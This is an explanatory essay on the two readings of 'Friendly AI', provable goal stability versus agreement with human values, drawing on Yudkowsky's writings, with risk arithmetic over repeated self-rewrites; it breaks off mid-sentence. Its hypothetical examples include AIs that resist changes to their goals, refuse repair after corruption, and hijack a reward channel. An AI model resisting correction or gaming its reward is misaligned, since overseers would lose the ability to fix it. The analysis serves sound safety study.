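# The Meaning of "Friendly AI": Provable Goal Stability or Agreement with Human Values

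## Where the term came from and what is in dispute

"Friendly AI" is a term for artificial intelligence that would benefit people and not harm them, even after becoming far more capable than its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, introduced it in 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The term was common for more than a decade among people who worried about superintelligent machines, but most researchers now say "alignment". Its users disagreed about what it meant. Some used it for an AI that provably keeps its original goal when it rewrites itself, and others for an AI whose goals agree with human values.

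An AI could be "Friendly" in the sense of having provably stable goals without sharing human values. Suppose a company builds an AI to run its paperclip factory and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, for ever. The AI can rewrite its own program, but the engineers have a sound mathematical proof that no rewrite will ever change the goal. The paperclip maker is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and the story usually ends badly for people, because the goal gives them no weight and they occupy land, metal and energy that could become paperclips. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue more generally in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want to take the resources that people depend on, and that people might be no better placed to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are to negotiate with us.

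The paperclip AI is Friendly if the word means provable goal stability, since its goal is provably stable. It is clearly not Friendly if the word means agreement with human values. It also fails a combined reading, on which an AI must have a good goal and keep it. An AI that starts with admirable goals but has lost them forty rewrites later would separate the combined reading from the values reading. Someone who looks only at whether the goals are good could call its early versions Friendly, but on the combined reading it was never Friendly, because it did not keep those goals.

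Someone who calls the paperclip AI "Friendly" can still think it is unsafe. They can say that "Friendly" refers only to the part of the engineering that keeps a goal fixed, and that choosing a goal worth keeping is a separate task. The dispute is therefore partly about which task the word describes.

### Optimisers, goals and programs that rewrite themselves

An optimiser is a system that picks its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. A thermostat does something similar but much simpler. The one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) steers a room towards 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heating at 72, but it has no model of the room and makes no plans. A full optimiser has a model of the world, predicts what each available action would lead to, and takes the one with the best predicted result. This can make its results easier to predict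 than its actions. *Optimization*, an online entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, gives the example of a game against Magnus Carlsen or the chess program Stockfish, where it is much easier to predict that they will win than to predict how.

"Best" needs a measure, and the usual one is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. For the paperclip AI the number is simply the count of paperclips. Since the AI cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it weighs each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

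expected utility of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

An AI that values only paperclips might have to choose between a plan certain to yield 1,000 of them and one with a one-in-ten chance of yielding 50,000 and otherwise none. The expected utilities are 1,000 and 5,000, so the AI takes the gamble. The gamble's other effects, including what happens to the neighbours, matter to the choice only if they change the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky's 2001 text uses "desirability" to mean much the same thing as expected utility. In one of its diagrams, an action scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, so the mind acts.

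Self-modification means an AI rewriting its own code or building a successor to replace itself. When each version is better than the last at producing the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The idea is older than Friendly AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky called an AI designed to improve itself in this way a "seed AI".

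An ordinary program only raises the question of what it is for. A program that rewrites itself also raises the question of whether later versions will keep the same goal. These questions are independent. An AI may have a good goal and lose it through a bug in one of its rewrites, or it may have a terrible goal and preserve it perfectly.

There is a simple argument that a competent optimiser will tend to keep its goal without anyone locking it in place. Suppose the paperclip AI, which now expects to make a million paperclips a year, considers two rewrites of its code. Both would double its speed, but the second would also change its goal from paperclips to staples. The AI predicts two million paperclips a year from the first rewrite and almost none from the second. It scores both with its current utility function, because it has no other, so it adopts the first and rejects the second. Yudkowsky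 made this argument for a benevolent AI in 2001. He wrote that a self-modifying Friendly AI would not want to change its goals, because it would expect unFriendly goals to produce unFriendly events and would count that as a reason against adopting them.

The argument covers only deliberate changes by an AI that correctly predicts what its new code will do. It leaves out slips, bugs and bad predictions, which is why some people came to ask for a proof. It also works equally well for any goal. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction published on the website KurzweilAI.net in May 2001, gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose final goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI predicts that with a new goal it would paint cars red. That is a worse result by its present goal, so it resists the change. The article classes this as a failure, because the people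 then explaining the new term saw a machine that held firmly to a trivial goal as an example of what to avoid.

### What the 2001 document defines

*Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text, circulated in drafts from early 2001, and version 1.0 came out on 15 June. Near the start, Yudkowsky defines the term as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers all such systems, however far beyond human ability they go, so he rules out any solution that depends on the AI being dim or misinformed. Such a solution might work for a while but would then fail completely.

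Yudkowsky defines the term by external behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly, and says it implies no particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He later adds that even behaviour is only a means, since people care about external results. In a deliberately silly example, he says that always choosing the first option in alphabetical order would be an entirely acceptable way for an AI to make decisions if it produced Friendly behaviour and the system stayed Friendly as it modified itself. These two conditions correspond to the term's two later meanings, and he requires both.

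Yudkowsky defines friendly behaviour only loosely, and says that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers. His own brief summary includes an end to "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and his working model is that an AI should respect what individuals want for themselves. In response to the objection that all morality is relative, he proposes a minimal standard: if 95 per cent of people agree that it would be bad for an AI to wipe out humanity, the programmers have at least one definite target. He also discusses an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics, and exterminates humanity while turning the whole solar system into computing hardware for the task. This is essentially the paperclip case. Yudkowsky treats the AI as obviously unfriendly, and remarks that the story works as an objection only because everyone who hears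 it already recognises this.

So far this is the values reading, stated in everyday words. But the emphasis shifts when the text divides the work of building a Friendly AI into three problems, called content, acquisition and structure.

Content is the problem of getting a particular decision right, such as how a medical AI should respond when a dying patient asks it to stop treatment. Acquisition is the problem of building an AI that can learn the right response, for instance by asking people about such cases and the reasons for their answers. Structure is the problem of building an AI that *wants* to learn this, meaning only that its goal system ranks learning it above not learning it. An AI might be able to work out what its makers would say about the dying patient but have no goal that the answer would serve.

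Yudkowsky thinks acquisition is probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but any AI clever enough to be dangerous will have a general ability to learn, so AI research must solve most of that problem anyway. Content resembles other knowledge that an AI has to acquire and correct. "It is the structural problem that is unique to Friendly AI", he writes. He compares a good structure to a funnel through which programmers pour moral knowledge into the AI. The AI finds this funnel desirable at every point along the way. With such a structure, mistakes in content are small risks because the AI will help fix them. Without it, he says, theorising about content is great fun and worse than useless.

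### How one text supports two meanings

The definition supports the values reading, as does the glossary at the back, which defines Friendliness as the set of "actions, behaviors, and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent". Other passages support the stability reading. Yudkowsky says the distinctive part of the field is about how an AI relates to its own goals. He asks that Friendliness survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, its picture of the world, its architecture and even its philosophy, as well as stray radiation flipping bits in the hardware. He says that once a self-modifying AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". A reader could easily conclude from these passages that Friendly AI theory is simply the theory of goals that last.

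Two things in the 2001 text count against reading "Friendly AI" as provable goal stability. First, the glossary includes Yudkowsky's Law of Pragmatism, which holds that any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. Someone who believes that is not asking for an AI with provably stable goals. Second, he wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, open to correction by the programmers. Unlike the paperclip AI, it would drop a mistaken goal instead of defending it. The aim of being Friendly had to persist, but the first written version of the goal could be discarded.

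Judging by the text alone, the original definition fits the values reading better, although most of the original work was about stability. The demand for proof came later. In January 2005, in a message to the SL4 mailing list titled *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness technically as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a precisely stated property that stays true through every change, so "Its goal is to make paperclips" could be one. Yudkowsky adds that the definition does not address how to choose the right invariant.

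### The capital letter

Yudkowsky wrote "Friendly" with a capital F to mark it as a term of art. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he explained that the capital was meant to avoid confusion with the intuitive sense of the word. A Friendly AI need not be chatty or warm.

The capital F marks "Friendly" as a technical term, but it had several technical meanings from the start. The 2001 glossary lists three for "Friendly AI": the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is Friendly at the moment. These senses can conflict. Another entry says that an AI is "unFriendly" if its makers did not use Friendly AI design principles, so a thoroughly benevolent machine built by some other method would be a Friendly AI by its present conduct and an unFriendly one by its design. The 2008 chapter added another definition, "an AI created with specified motivations". Read literally,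 this would include the paperclip AI, though the same passage also mentions wanting to build "a nice AI".

In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hallquist (2012) listed the definitions he had found in papers and on the Singularity Institute's website. One covered AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity, another covered AI systems "designed to be of low risk", and a third, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the institute, covered AI with "a stable, desirable utility function". The third is a short form of the combined reading. Hallquist worried that people who shifted between broad and narrow definitions might come to favour the narrow approach without having argued for it.

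Most of these uses fall under one of three readings:

- **The stability reading:** an AI is Friendly if it provably keeps its goal as it modifies itself, whatever that goal is.
- **The values reading:** an AI is Friendly if its goals, or the results of its pursuing them, agree with human values.
- **The combined reading:** an AI is Friendly only if its goal is good for humans and also stays the same as the AI modifies itself.

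## Friendly AI as a goal that provably survives self-modification

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that anything with a provably correct implementation was too simple to add much to intelligence, but in 2004 he wanted an AI that would prove each new version of itself faithful to its goal. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) recounts how, in late 2002, he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, to the extent that they would have done anything coherent, the result would have been a catastrophe. He had known that he might be making a fundamental mistake and had argued carefully for tolerating that risk, but he now thought that a good argument for taking a risk does not make it smaller. He wrote that the only policy that could have saved him was to refuse to go any further until he was certain that the next step was safe.

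A commenter under that post argued that any robust solution would have to be programming based on proofs. The commenter's example was an overflow error, in which a number becomes too large for the space a program has set aside for it. Such a bug might raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50. The AI would then act as if cheesecake mattered more than everything else, even though nobody had decided that it should.

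The best argument for the stability reading builds on this worry about accidents, using Yudkowsky's writing from 2004 to 2008 and arithmetic about small risks that an AI takes repeatedly.

### The 2004 conversation

In May 2004 Yudkowsky discussed the problem in an online chat with someone called James, who could not see how anyone would make a provably safe implementation. In *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*, Metaqualia (2004) quoted the chat on the SL4 mailing list and paraphrased each remark to show that an ordinary person could understand all of it.

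Yudkowsky's answer to James was to begin with a "well-specified abstract invariant" and then construct a process that obeys it deductively, not just probably. Obeying the invariant would include building only such further editions of itself as provably obey it too. This works like mathematical induction. The programmers prove that version 1 keeps the goal and will build only successors that provably keep it. Version 2 then has the same two properties, and so does version 3. Nobody has to inspect version 1,000,000, which may be far too complicated for any person to follow. (Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for a program to trust a successor's proofs in this way, a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff take up in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).)

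James asked how one could prove that the invariant would constrain the AI's behaviour correctly in every case. Yudkowsky conceded that no proof could show this. The effects of an action on the outside world are uncertain, so a proof can cover only the parts of reality that the AI controls almost completely, such as its own transistors. For the paperclip AI, a proof might establish that every later version picks the action it calculates will yield the most paperclips, but it could not establish that a delivery of steel wire will arrive on Tuesday.

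In their 2010 paper for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues use Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to make the same distinction. Inspecting its program cannot show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. They argue that a guarantee limited to motives would still be worth having, because an AI whose tactic fails can update its picture of the world and try again, while one that damages its own goal during a rewrite may stop pursuing it.

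Yudkowsky also told James in the chat what stability leaves out. He said the hard part of Friendly AI theory is describing an invariant such that, if it holds, people would recognise the AI as Friendly. A goal of making humans smile, for instance, might end in a universe full of tiny smiley faces. He tentatively proposed an invariant that pointed to the goals inside people's heads, since people cannot write those goals out, and a rule against extrapolating them once the results became too chaotic. He admitted that he did not properly understand the problem, and that he could tell his grasp of it was slipping in places.

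*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) ranks three problems by difficulty. Keeping an invariant in a self-modifying goal system is the easiest, and Yudkowsky calls it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Choosing something nice for the AI to do is harder, and designing a framework for invariants that does not automatically wipe out the human species is hardest. His list of ways to wipe out humanity includes self-modification by probabilistic methods that hold no target fixed, such as directed evolution, and flawless deductive self-improvement towards an invariant that the programmers misunderstood. "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means", he wrote, and compared the two to wanting to fly to London and explaining a Boeing 747. Using "Friendly" to mean provably stable therefore gives the name of the end to part of the means.

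### The four problems of 2005

The January 2005 post that defines Friendliness as a provable invariant is the best single text for the stability reading. Yudkowsky called a model "technical" if it put nearly all of its probability on a small set of possible outcomes. To be assured of Friendliness, he wanted a model of the AI that put essentially all its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the starting code, the starting data and chips that worked as their designer promised. The programmers would write this model into the AI and ask it to verify that its own code satisfied the invariant.

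"Friendly outcomes" already has the values sense here, just before the technical definition arrives. The post then divides Friendly AI into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants such that someone can prove that a self-improving optimiser stays within them.
2. Given one of these invariants, build an optimiser that proves that it follows it.
3. Find a formal, checkable procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant.
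4. Intend something good.

Problem 1 concerns what kind of statement a proof could cover. "Be good to people" is too vague to prove anything about, but "choose the action with the highest expected utility, calculated in this way" might be precise enough. Problem 2 concerns construction, and Yudkowsky allowed the AI's proof to be conditional. For example, it might show that the AI is stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts this assumption.

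Solving both of these problems would achieve goal stability. Someone could then build the paperclip AI and guarantee that its goal would remain making paperclips.

Problem 3 concerns the gap between what programmers write and what they mean. Yudkowsky's example is a self-improving version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. This version provably keeps the invariant "maximise the reward channel", and people deliver the reward by pressing a big green button. The AI might make "reward channel" refer to an internal counter that fits the formal definition but that it can raise at any time. Yudkowsky writes, "The result would obey the theorem, but you would have proved something unhelpful." If the AI left the definition alone, it would reshape everything within its reach to keep the reward as high as possible, and would give human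 lives no weight.

He wanted the AI to check its code against the invariant and also to check the invariant against the programmers. He did not want to set an invariant in motion "like a stone rolling down a hill" and hope he had typed what he wanted. The AI would treat its makers as a fallible part of the process that produced it, examine that whole process, and report anything a human being would call a mistake. He was still trying to work out how to do this.

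Problem 3 also affects problem 1, because the class of invariants has to be rich enough to express whatever the translation procedure produces. Engineers therefore may not be able to finish the work on stability first, as a separate job. A proof method might work very well for "make paperclips" but be unable to express "do what humanity would want". The engineers would then have to start again on stability once they knew which goal to preserve.

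The post contains only the three words about problem 4. If the paperclip company truly wanted paperclips above everything else, it intended something bad and failed at problem 4. If it only wanted a profitable factory, it wrote down the wrong goal, which is a failure at problem 3.

A defender of the stability reading can fairly point out that the definition literally makes Friendliness the provable invariant, and that problems 3 and 4 are about which invariant to choose. But Yudkowsky introduces the list as a breakdown of "FAI" as a whole, so by his account solving only the stability problems would be half the work. In 2004 he had described that half as the easier one.

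### "An AI created with specified motivations"

Yudkowsky next defined the term in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that he had in draft by August 2006 and that came out in 2008. In a message announcing it, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links to it from *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2001 definition had mentioned benefiting humans, but newcomers who followed the new links read instead that "Friendly AI" named both a body of technique and its product, "an AI created with specified motivations".

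The words before that phrase also suit the stability reading. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) first says how good it would be if humanity could create a powerful optimisation process "with a particular target". Read literally, this treats specifying a target as the general skill and building a nice AI as one use of it.

The chapter's next section makes the literal reading hard to maintain. It divides the ways an attempt at Friendly AI can fail into technical failure, where the code does not work as its programmers think, and philosophical failure, where they succeed in building the wrong thing and so help nobody. An AI that faithfully pursued a badly chosen target would be a success on the stability reading but a philosophical failure under this division. Hallquist, who quoted the phrase about specified motivations in 2012, also thought people clearly meant more than that by "Friendly AI".

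The chapter's account of how a goal might last gives more support to the stability reading. Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code and break any constraint. He repeated his 2001 answer that being able to change its goal would not make an AI want to. He compared the change to a pill that would make him enjoy murder, which he would refuse to take.

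That leaves mistakes, and here he turned to the makers of computer chips. A company cannot issue a patch for a chip with 155 million transistors once it has sold it, so the engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the next intermediate step, a complex program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every line. Human mathematicians overlook errors, and theorem-proving programs of that period got lost among the possible steps if nobody guided them, but the combination worked. A formal proof of ten billion steps, he wrote, is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI able both to invent large designs and to check them this strictly might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a great many rewrites. He presented this as one possible way and did not develop it. (To the objection from Rice's theorem, that no method can predict what arbitrary programs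 will do, he answered that engineers pick designs they can understand.)

### The arithmetic of a billion rewrites

Chip makers use proof because a recall is expensive. The argument for proving that an AI's goal will survive self-modification depends on how many times the AI will rewrite itself. The figure is a million sequential code changes in the institute's 2010 paper and a billion in other discussions.

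Suppose that each rewrite has a chance p of corrupting the goal, that p stays the same throughout, and that what happens in one rewrite has no bearing on the next. The goal survives a single rewrite with probability 1 − p, so it survives n of them with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The product np is the number of corruptions one would expect along the way.

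| Chance that one rewrite corrupts the goal | Goal survives a million rewrites | Goal survives a billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10^-6) | about 37% | about e^-1000 |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | about 99.9% | about 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10^-11) | about 99.999% | about 99% |

A human programmer who made only one damaging error in a million rewrites would have a superb record. At that rate, though, a goal would have an even chance of surviving about 693,000 rewrites and a less than 1 in 10^434 chance of surviving a billion.

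In this model, only a narrow range of values for p, the error rate per rewrite, gives an AI a middling chance of keeping its goal. For a 40 per cent chance of keeping it through a billion rewrites, p must be about nine in ten billion. If p is ten times larger, the chance falls to about one in ten thousand. So people who feel that some informal method "might have a 40 per cent chance of working" are unknowingly claiming to know a tiny error rate quite precisely. If they have no idea what p is, they should expect the chance to be close to 0 or close to 100 per cent, and they have no particular reason to expect the latter.

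Testing cannot show that p, the chance of failure per rewrite, is low enough. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in 100 billion, an engineer would need to watch about 300 billion trial rewrites without a failure. Even then, the trials would come from early versions of the AI, so they would be weak evidence about rewrites by later versions that work quite differently.

Proof is attractive because most of the risk does not build up as the AI rewrites itself. Suppose the AI adopts a rewrite only when a checker has approved a formal proof that it preserves the goal. The checker, the axioms or the description of the hardware might be faulty, but all the rewrites share these. If this one-off risk is q and the remaining risk per rewrite is r, the goal's chance of surviving n rewrites is roughly (1 − q)(1 − r)^n. With q at 5 per cent and r at one in ten trillion, the goal has about a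 95 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites. Under a method with no one-off risk but a per-rewrite risk of one in a million, it has almost no chance.

### Are the errors independent?

The high estimates of cumulative risk depend on errors in different rewrites being independent, but the low estimates hold however the errors are related. If each of n rewrites has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that at least one does cannot exceed n times p. With p at one in 100 billion, a billion rewrites carry at most a 1 per cent risk.

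Errors could easily be correlated, since they may all come from the same flaw in the AI's method. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the method is perfect and a 50 per cent chance that it corrupts the goal once in a million rewrites. The average error rate is then one in two million. If errors were independent at that rate, the chance of surviving a billion rewrites would be e^-500, but here it is 50 per cent. All of this huge improvement comes from the possibility that the method is perfect, so correlation offers little reassurance to someone who has no reason to think their method might be.

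The error rate may also fall. If the first rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the second 0.1 per cent, the third 0.01 per cent and so on, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the series goes on. An AI that gets better at programming might well make fewer mistakes, but it would also be making larger changes to a more complicated system. The total risk stays this low only if the error rate falls fast and keeps falling, so anyone who relies on this argument needs to explain what would make the rate fall.

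Later checks might also catch the errors. If an AI has a chance p of corrupting its goal in each rewrite and later repairs a share c of those errors, the effective rate is p(1 − c). Reducing a rate of one in a million to one in 100 billion would require it to repair 99.999 per cent of them. The paperclip AI turned down the staples rewrite because it scored the change by its existing goal. If a bug had already turned it into a staple maker, it would score the repair by the staples goal and turn that down too. The check therefore has to happen before the AI adopts the new code, or be done by something the error has not affected, such as a protected copy of the old version or a person who can still intervene.

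Matt Mahoney, a member of a mailing list on artificial general intelligence, argued that the makers of a friendly AI must get it right, and that each AI must then get it right when it builds a more powerful one, without a single mistake along the way. In an email to the list, Michael Wilson, who directed research at a company called Bitphase AI, granted that an AI might fix flaws in the original theory, but said it would have to do so quickly and correctly, and would need an accurate description of what the theory was meant to achieve. Any flaws it missed would probably move its goals outside the range that humans want.

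If full proof turned out to be impossibly hard, he would fall back on a hybrid theory. It would use provable constraints to narrow the AI's possible behaviour, then a probability calculation, perhaps with experimental evidence, to show that the AI would very likely stay Friendly. His main worry was that any serious uncertainty that builds up from one rewrite to the next soon makes the theory useless for a rapidly improving AI. He added that people make bad mistakes when they reason about probabilities, even with formal tools. He thought proof was better if it was available, and he wanted many layers of redundancy around it anyway.

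The argument shows that a constant, independent risk of error at each rewrite would be ruinous, and that proof would remove that risk. Ruin might also be avoided if errors were correlated, if the error rate fell over time, or if errors were reliably repaired. The case for proof is strongest where nobody can explain why one of these conditions should hold.

### How much safety the proof was meant to give

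Critics sometimes took the demand for proof as a demand for perfect safety. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute, objects that the institute's future proof of Friendliness may be wrong. It adds that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat mathematical claims as uncertain, and that the same principle applies to proofs of Friendliness. This is correct, but a faulty proof is part of the one-off risk q in the arithmetic above. It justifies adding other safeguards, but not choosing a method whose risk grows with every rewrite.

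In a comment, Danielle Fong questioned the claim that a cleanly designed AI could make a billion upgrades in a row with deterministic guarantees of correctness. Fong accepted that each subsystem might be correct but asked whether the whole system would necessarily be better, given that no intelligent system can know how it would react to everything. Fong thought probabilistic guarantees might carry an AI through a billion upgrades in a very orderly environment, though even that seemed risky. Part of this objection does not apply to the stability claim, which allows a rewrite that makes the AI slower as long as its goal stays the same. The inside of a computer chip is also about as orderly an environment as engineers know how to make. The point about whole systems is harder to answer, because what an AI pursues depends on how its parts work together, and a separate proof for each part would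 not show what the whole system pursues.

Yudkowsky never promised zero risk. In the 2005 post he wanted to allow for errors in the transistors and in the chip's specification, and to require that no single flipped bit could destroy the system. His model was a calculation by the engineer Eric Drexler, which gave a failure probability of 10^-64 for a mechanical logic unit built from individually unreliable atoms. He hoped for much less certainty, "say, 90% probability", that the invariant would match what the programmers intended. Even with a perfect proof of stability, that would leave about one chance in ten that the programmers had permanently fixed a goal they did not mean.

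## Friendly AI as agreement with human values

The main argument for the values reading is that people want a Friendly AI because of what it would do for them. They care whether its goal is stable mainly because they fear what it would do if it lost a good one.

A stable goal can be disastrous even when it sounds kind. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who solved all the deep technical problems of Friendly AI without thinking carefully about what the AI should do. The result might resemble Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. The robots' goal never changes, so with a suitable proof they would count as Friendly on the stability reading, even though hardly anyone living under them would call them friendly.

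Most people have used "friendly AI" to refer to an AI's effect on people. In about 2014, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* described it as a general AI with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". It also quoted a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who explained friendliness as a desire not to harm humans and wanted utility functions that would "remain friendly" as AI systems changed. That wording separates being friendly from staying friendly. LessWrong's wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* at one time gave the term two meanings: any general AI with a positive effect, or the particular designs that Yudkowsky thought were the only ones likely to have such an effect. Even the narrower meaning depends on how a design would affect people.

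Yudkowsky chose the word "friendly" and in 2001 explained it by pointing to its ordinary meaning. This weakens a possible defense of the stability reading, that a technical term need not follow ordinary speech.

### Beneficial, low-risk or ideal

People who define Friendliness by its results have disagreed about how good the results must be. In *What is Friendly AI?*, the Singularity Institute asked for actions that are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity", which allows some harm and much missed opportunity. In a paper on "Oracle AI" (AI that only answers questions), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked for systems designed to be low-risk. One of them wrote in a comment under Hallquist's post that the real challenge was to build a superintelligent AI that people would survive, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that". The most demanding definition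 requires the AI's goal to be an ideal extrapolation of human values, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder.

Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligent oracle that answers only questions about chess. It never lies, never tries to leave its computer and never harms anyone. It is Friendly if the word means low-risk. It is also marginally Friendly if the word means beneficial on the whole, since chess players get excellent advice. If they stopped asking, it would no longer do any good, but it would be as safe as before. It is not Friendly if the word means matching an ideal extrapolation of human values, because people who had thought carefully about what to do with a superintelligence would not use it only for chess. LessWrong's editors would probably call it neither Friendly nor Unfriendly, as they came to class safe oracles that do not push strongly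 towards good or bad outcomes.

The more useful an oracle is, the more of our values it would need to share to be safe. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as the questioner does. If someone asks for a cure for cancer and the treatment would also make everyone infertile, the oracle needs to notice this and consider it worth mentioning. An oracle that reliably gives such warnings must have a good grasp of what people care about and some disposition to act on it. Yudkowsky therefore thought the idea should be called "Friendly Oracle AI".

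Anyone who judges an AI by its effects must decide whether to count its actual effects or the effects people had reason to expect. On the discussion page of the LessWrong entry, one contributor imagined an AI that flips a fair coin. On heads it destroys humanity, on tails it solves an open problem in mathematics, and either way it then destroys itself. If the coin lands tails, the AI has had only a good effect, but the contributor thought it silly to call it Friendly. Vladimir Nesov, who had defended the simple definition by effects, replied that people should judge a system by what they expect of it. He added that solving one mathematical problem is far from the best thing to do with the world, so even if the coin lands tails, the AI should not count as Friendly.

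If expected results count toward Friendliness, goal stability still matters, because an AI that is likely to lose its good goal can't be expected to produce good results. Under the human-values definition, however, stability is a reason to expect an AI to be Friendly rather than part of what "Friendly" means.

### The 2001 definition: what people share

An AI can aim at agreement with human values only if someone can say what those values are and whose they are. Yudkowsky first tried to do this in a section of *Creating Friendly AI* called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". Earlier in the text, he separates people's values from their opinions about facts. In his example, two parties on an imaginary planet, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, and they disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller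 would find out which side has fewer accidents and send the cars there, without needing to join either party.

The definition divides each person into three layers. The "panhuman" layer holds each piece of complex mental equipment that at least 99 per cent of people have. The "Gaussian" layer holds traits that vary along a bell curve, such as an ability or the strength of an emotion. The personality layer holds beliefs, memes and everything else a person has picked up. The AI would start by learning how its programmers make moral judgements, but would eventually rely only on the panhuman and Gaussian layers. A vegetarian programmer and a meat-eating one should therefore produce the same AI.

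To combine billions of people's preferences into one standard, Yudkowsky pictured each person's version of a preference as a cloud of points and overlaid the clouds. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, since each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce one another, like the light waves in a laser.

Yudkowsky gives the example of two children with a candy bar. The boy wants all of it and the girl wants to split it evenly. Giving the boy three-quarters would be halfway between the two proposals, but Yudkowsky says the fair split is half each. If 95 per cent of people agree that an equal split is fair, the remaining 5 per cent, who each claim the entire solar system, do not affect the result.

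Wishes cancel out in this way when each favours a different person, but group loyalties are harder to deal with. If a billion people want their shared religion to rule everyone else, their wishes reinforce one another just as altruistic ones do. Yudkowsky could reply that the religion belongs to the personality layer, but the readiness to favour one's own side looks as panhuman as altruism.

He did not need people to agree about everything. He asked that they agree at minimum that an AI should not wipe out humanity, and that the definition be at least as safe as turning any living person into a superintelligence. Any question it left open also had to matter far less to each person than the benefits everyone would share, so that nobody would have much reason to fight over it.

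### Coherent extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky was defining Friendliness through coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which builds on the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

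Fred lacks only one fact about the boxes, but he would need to change much more before he could say what a Friendly AI's code should look like, because Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Years of education might enable him to answer, but might also turn him into someone today's Fred would not recognise. Today's Fred still has relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

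CEV is a proposal that an AI work out what humanity would want after this kind of improvement, and act on the answer. Yudkowsky defined it in what he called poetic terms and then explained each phrase:

- **"Knew more":** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **"Thought faster":** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
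- **"Were more the people we wished we were":** Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
- **"Had grown up farther together":** The AI predicts how people would develop in one another's company, and not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.
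- **"The extrapolation converges rather than diverges":** Where nobody can yet predict what humanity will decide, the AI leaves the options open and waits.
- **"Our wishes cohere rather than interfere":** Strength and clarity count as well as numbers. A weak, confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent.
- **"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated":** The AI takes into account only those desires that people would want it to take into account.
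- **"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted":** The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

The AI would also track how reliable its conclusions were. Yudkowsky called a volition "spread" if it was unpredictable, "muddled" if it contradicted itself, and "distant" if the present person would struggle to understand it. As these problems grew, the AI would quickly become less willing to push people towards something but would stay fairly willing to hold them back. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes proved too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather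 than guess.

A short list of moral principles would be much simpler than all this. Yudkowsky's objection is that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. As a rough model, he treats human values as a sum of separate parts:

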